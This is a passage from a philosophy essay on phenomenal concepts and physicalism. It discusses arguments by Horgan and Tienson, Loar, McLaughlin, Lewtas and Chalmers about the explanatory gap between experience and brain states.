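Horgan and Tienson point out in a note that thinking of something *otherwise than as* physical, as in step 1, is weaker than thinking of it *as* non-physical. Thinking of a neighbour without thinking of her as a dentist, for example, is different from thinking that she isn't one. New wave materialists accept step 1 in this weaker sense, because they hold that reflecting on how a pain feels won't reveal that it is a brain state.

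Horgan and Tienson use an example from Loar to show why they also need step 2. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess surprisingly well whether lines shown there are horizontal or vertical. Loar imagined someone who could recognise their own inner states in the same way, thinking "that state again" when a certain state recurred, though it felt like nothing. Their concept of the state would be recognitional and independent of neuroscience, but not phenomenal.

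So Loar had to distinguish recognising a pain from this blank recognition. He said that a pain presents itself, and that we grasp what it essentially is. According to Horgan and Tienson, this claim captures what experience is like but commits him to step 2. If he withdraws the claim, he avoids the argument, but his theory no longer distinguishes feeling a pain from merely registering that some state has recurred.

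They find step 3 almost a tautology, because they don't see how a property could be physical if we grasp it as it really is and what we grasp isn't physical. They allow that an experience may have further aspects that we don't grasp by having it, and that these may be physical. But they think the aspect we do grasp would still be non-physical.

Horgan and Tienson's own distinction between the two wordings creates a problem for their argument. A child who has counted seven apples seems to grasp the number seven as it is in itself, and thinks of it otherwise than as a prime number. It doesn't follow that seven isn't prime. To conclude that the aspect we grasp is non-physical, they need more than the fact that our concept of it leaves open whether it is physical.

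They could answer that the child would discover that seven is prime by thinking about it long enough, whereas nobody could discover neurons by thinking about how a pain feels. This difference is real, but it is the explanatory gap again, and new wave materialists already accept the gap and deny that it shows anything about the nature of pain.

### Two meanings of "directly"

Two remarks by McLaughlin, both quoted by Lewtas, suggest a more specific reply. McLaughlin agrees that under a phenomenal concept an experience is "directly conceived as it is in itself", but he contrasts this with thinking of it through its relation to something else, as when we think of water as the stuff in rivers. He also denies that phenomenal concepts reveal anything about the essential nature of experiences, because "they simply name them or demonstrate them".

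The argument needs a single meaning of "directly" on which steps 2 and 3 are both true. The word can mean that a concept picks out a property without the help of any accidental feature, or that the concept reveals the property's nature. On the first meaning, step 2 is true, but step 3 has little support, since a bare name can pick out a physical property without revealing that it is physical. On the second, step 3 is much more plausible, but McLaughlin rejects step 2.

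Darragh Byrne's *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* defends the similar position that phenomenal concepts are "metaphysically neutral" and favour neither dualism nor physicalism. If that is right, thinking of a pain as a pain involves no mistake about its nature, just as thinking of a neighbour without knowing her job involves no mistake about her.

The reply works against the argument as stated. But if phenomenal concepts only name experiences, then thinking of a pain in terms of how it feels reveals nothing about what it is to feel pain. The philosopher Philip Goff, whom Lewtas discusses, thinks that stating this consequence clearly is nearly enough to refute the view. The consequence does sound very odd, because a person with a toothache seems to know at least something about what a toothache essentially is. McLaughlin could answer that having the toothache acquaints us with it, and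 that the concept needn't contain any information. He would then have to explain what this acquaintance is.

### Can two complete concepts differ so much?

Lewtas's own argument concerns materialists who hold instead that phenomenal concepts do reveal what experiences are. Goff calls a concept transparent if it reveals the whole essence of what it refers to, translucent if it reveals part, and opaque if it reveals none. The concept of a circle is transparent because it reveals that every point on a circle is equally far from the centre. The ordinary concept of water is opaque because it identifies water by how it looks and where we find it.

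Physicalists have to treat the concepts of a finished science as more or less transparent, Lewtas argues, because their main reason for being physicalists is that science describes the world so well. Suppose that phenomenal concepts are transparent too, and that pain has the essential properties A, B, C and D. Then:

1. The concept of a finished neuroscience represents pain as having A, B, C and D, just as they are.
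2. The phenomenal concept also represents pain as having A, B, C and D, just as they are.
3. So the two concepts represent pain in the same way, and anyone who had both could tell, just by thinking, that they pick out the same thing.
4. But new wave materialists say that nobody could tell this just by thinking.

So at least one of the concepts must leave something out or get something wrong. One might object that all descriptions are imprecise: "about a metre long" and "approximately 1.1 metres long" are different descriptions of the same log, and neither is perfectly accurate. Lewtas replies that we immediately see how both could describe one log, whereas pain and N seem to have nothing in common.

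The move to step 3 is less secure than it looks, because two concepts might represent the same properties in different formats. A score and a recording can both capture every note of a tune, yet a listener who can't read music won't know that they go together. But someone who fully understood both could match them. New wave materialists deny that any amount of understanding would let us match pain with N by thought alone, and it is hard to see how that could be true if each concept reveals everything essential about the same state.

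A materialist could instead deny that science is complete. Physics describes what an electron does, such as repelling other electrons, but perhaps an electron also has an inner nature that physics can't detect. If that nature were conscious, or helped make up consciousness, phenomenal concepts could reveal something that neuroscience leaves out. Lewtas thinks that anyone who says this is no longer a physicalist in the usual sense, because physicalists hold that nothing mental is basic and that science is our guide to what there is.

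The argument is a problem for Loar, who wrote that we can directly grasp one essence in two independent ways. It is much less of a problem for McLaughlin if he holds that phenomenal concepts are mere names. Lewtas accepts this, but complains that both philosophers shift between the two views.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers has a more general objection, which is supposed to work against any physical account of phenomenal concepts. Let P be a complete physical description of the world. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with whatever special features the account gives them. And let E describe our epistemic situation, meaning which of our beliefs about our experiences are true and how well justified they are. The materialist wants P to explain C, and C to explain E. Chalmers argues:

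1. We can conceive of P being true without E.
2. If so, we can conceive of P without C, or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P doesn't explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C doesn't explain E.
5. So either P doesn't explain C, or C doesn't explain E.

In support of step 1, Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. When the twin sees a tomato, she becomes able to sort red things by sight, and perhaps to think "I am in this state now". Mary learns what it is like to see red, but her twin has no experience of red and so has nothing of that sort to learn. Step 2 follows because, in the situation we are conceiving, the zombies either have the special concepts or lack them.

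Chalmers calls an account thin if its features are physically explicable but too weak to explain what Mary learns, and thick if they are strong enough to explain it but not physically explicable. He classifies the main accounts like this:

| Account | A phenomenal concept is | Type | What remains unexplained, according to Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and McLaughlin | A concept with its own role in thought and imagination | Thin | Why Mary gains knowledge, and not just beliefs that she couldn't have inferred |
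| Papineau's quotational account | A thought with the experience embedded in it | Thin | Why Mary learns more than "I am in this state" |
| Loar | An ability to recognise a state that presents itself | Thick | How a brain state could present itself to anyone |

One materialist answer is that zombies would be in the same epistemic situation as we are. Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond performing certain functions. The one who denies it would seem to be right, although a human who said the same would be wrong. Papineau also accepts the dilemma, and Chalmers reads his earlier book as implying that a silicon zombie would know its own states much as we know ours.

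That disagreement is hard to settle. Chalmers has a clear intuition that zombies know less than we do, and many people share it. But the materialist thinks zombies are impossible, and may reasonably doubt our intuitions about what they would know.

Another answer is that physical facts can explain something even if we can conceive of those facts without it. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even the facts about water can't be deduced by pure thought from the facts about molecules, although the molecules explain the water. Chalmers disagrees about water, and adds that if materialists could use this answer, they could apply it directly to pain and N and wouldn't need a theory of phenomenal concepts to deal with the explanatory gap.

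A materialist could also accept a second gap, between the brain and our phenomenal concepts. Chalmers considers this the most reasonable response, and he doesn't claim that his dilemma refutes the identity theory. If pain is N and this can't be explained further, the special features of the concept of pain could also be physical features with no further explanation. But then the theory of concepts gives no independent reason to think that a gap in our understanding is compatible with physicalism.

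This seems the right conclusion to draw from the dilemma. Philosophers who already accept the identity, because it is simpler or explains how pain can move a hand, can use phenomenal concepts to describe how we come to find it puzzling. Those who think the gap is evidence against the identity can say the account either takes the puzzling part for granted or leaves it out.

### Why this state feels this way

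Even a successful theory of phenomenal concepts would explain only why we see a gap between experience and brain state. Suppose that pain is brain state N and an itch is brain state M. If N were an itch and M a pain instead, Hill, Loar and Papineau could still give the same explanations in terms of imagination, recognition or quotation. So their theories don't explain why N hurts rather than itches.

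McLaughlin would say, as Paul Churchland did about colour, that there is nothing to explain about why brain state N is the experience it is. People ask why Cicero is Tully only when they want to know how one man came to have two names. A theory of phenomenal concepts answers the corresponding question about N, which is how we came to have two concepts of one state. If the identity is true, N could not have been an itch. We can conceive of a case in which it is one, but, as with zombies, that doesn't make the case possible.

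But people who know that Cicero is Tully can use what they know about Cicero to answer questions about Tully. The identity between pain and N isn't yet useful in that way. If neuroscientists found an unfamiliar pattern of activity in an octopus, they couldn't use the identity or the theory of concepts to determine whether the octopus was in pain. They would have to judge by how closely the pattern resembled the ones that people report as painful, and they don't know which resemblances matter.
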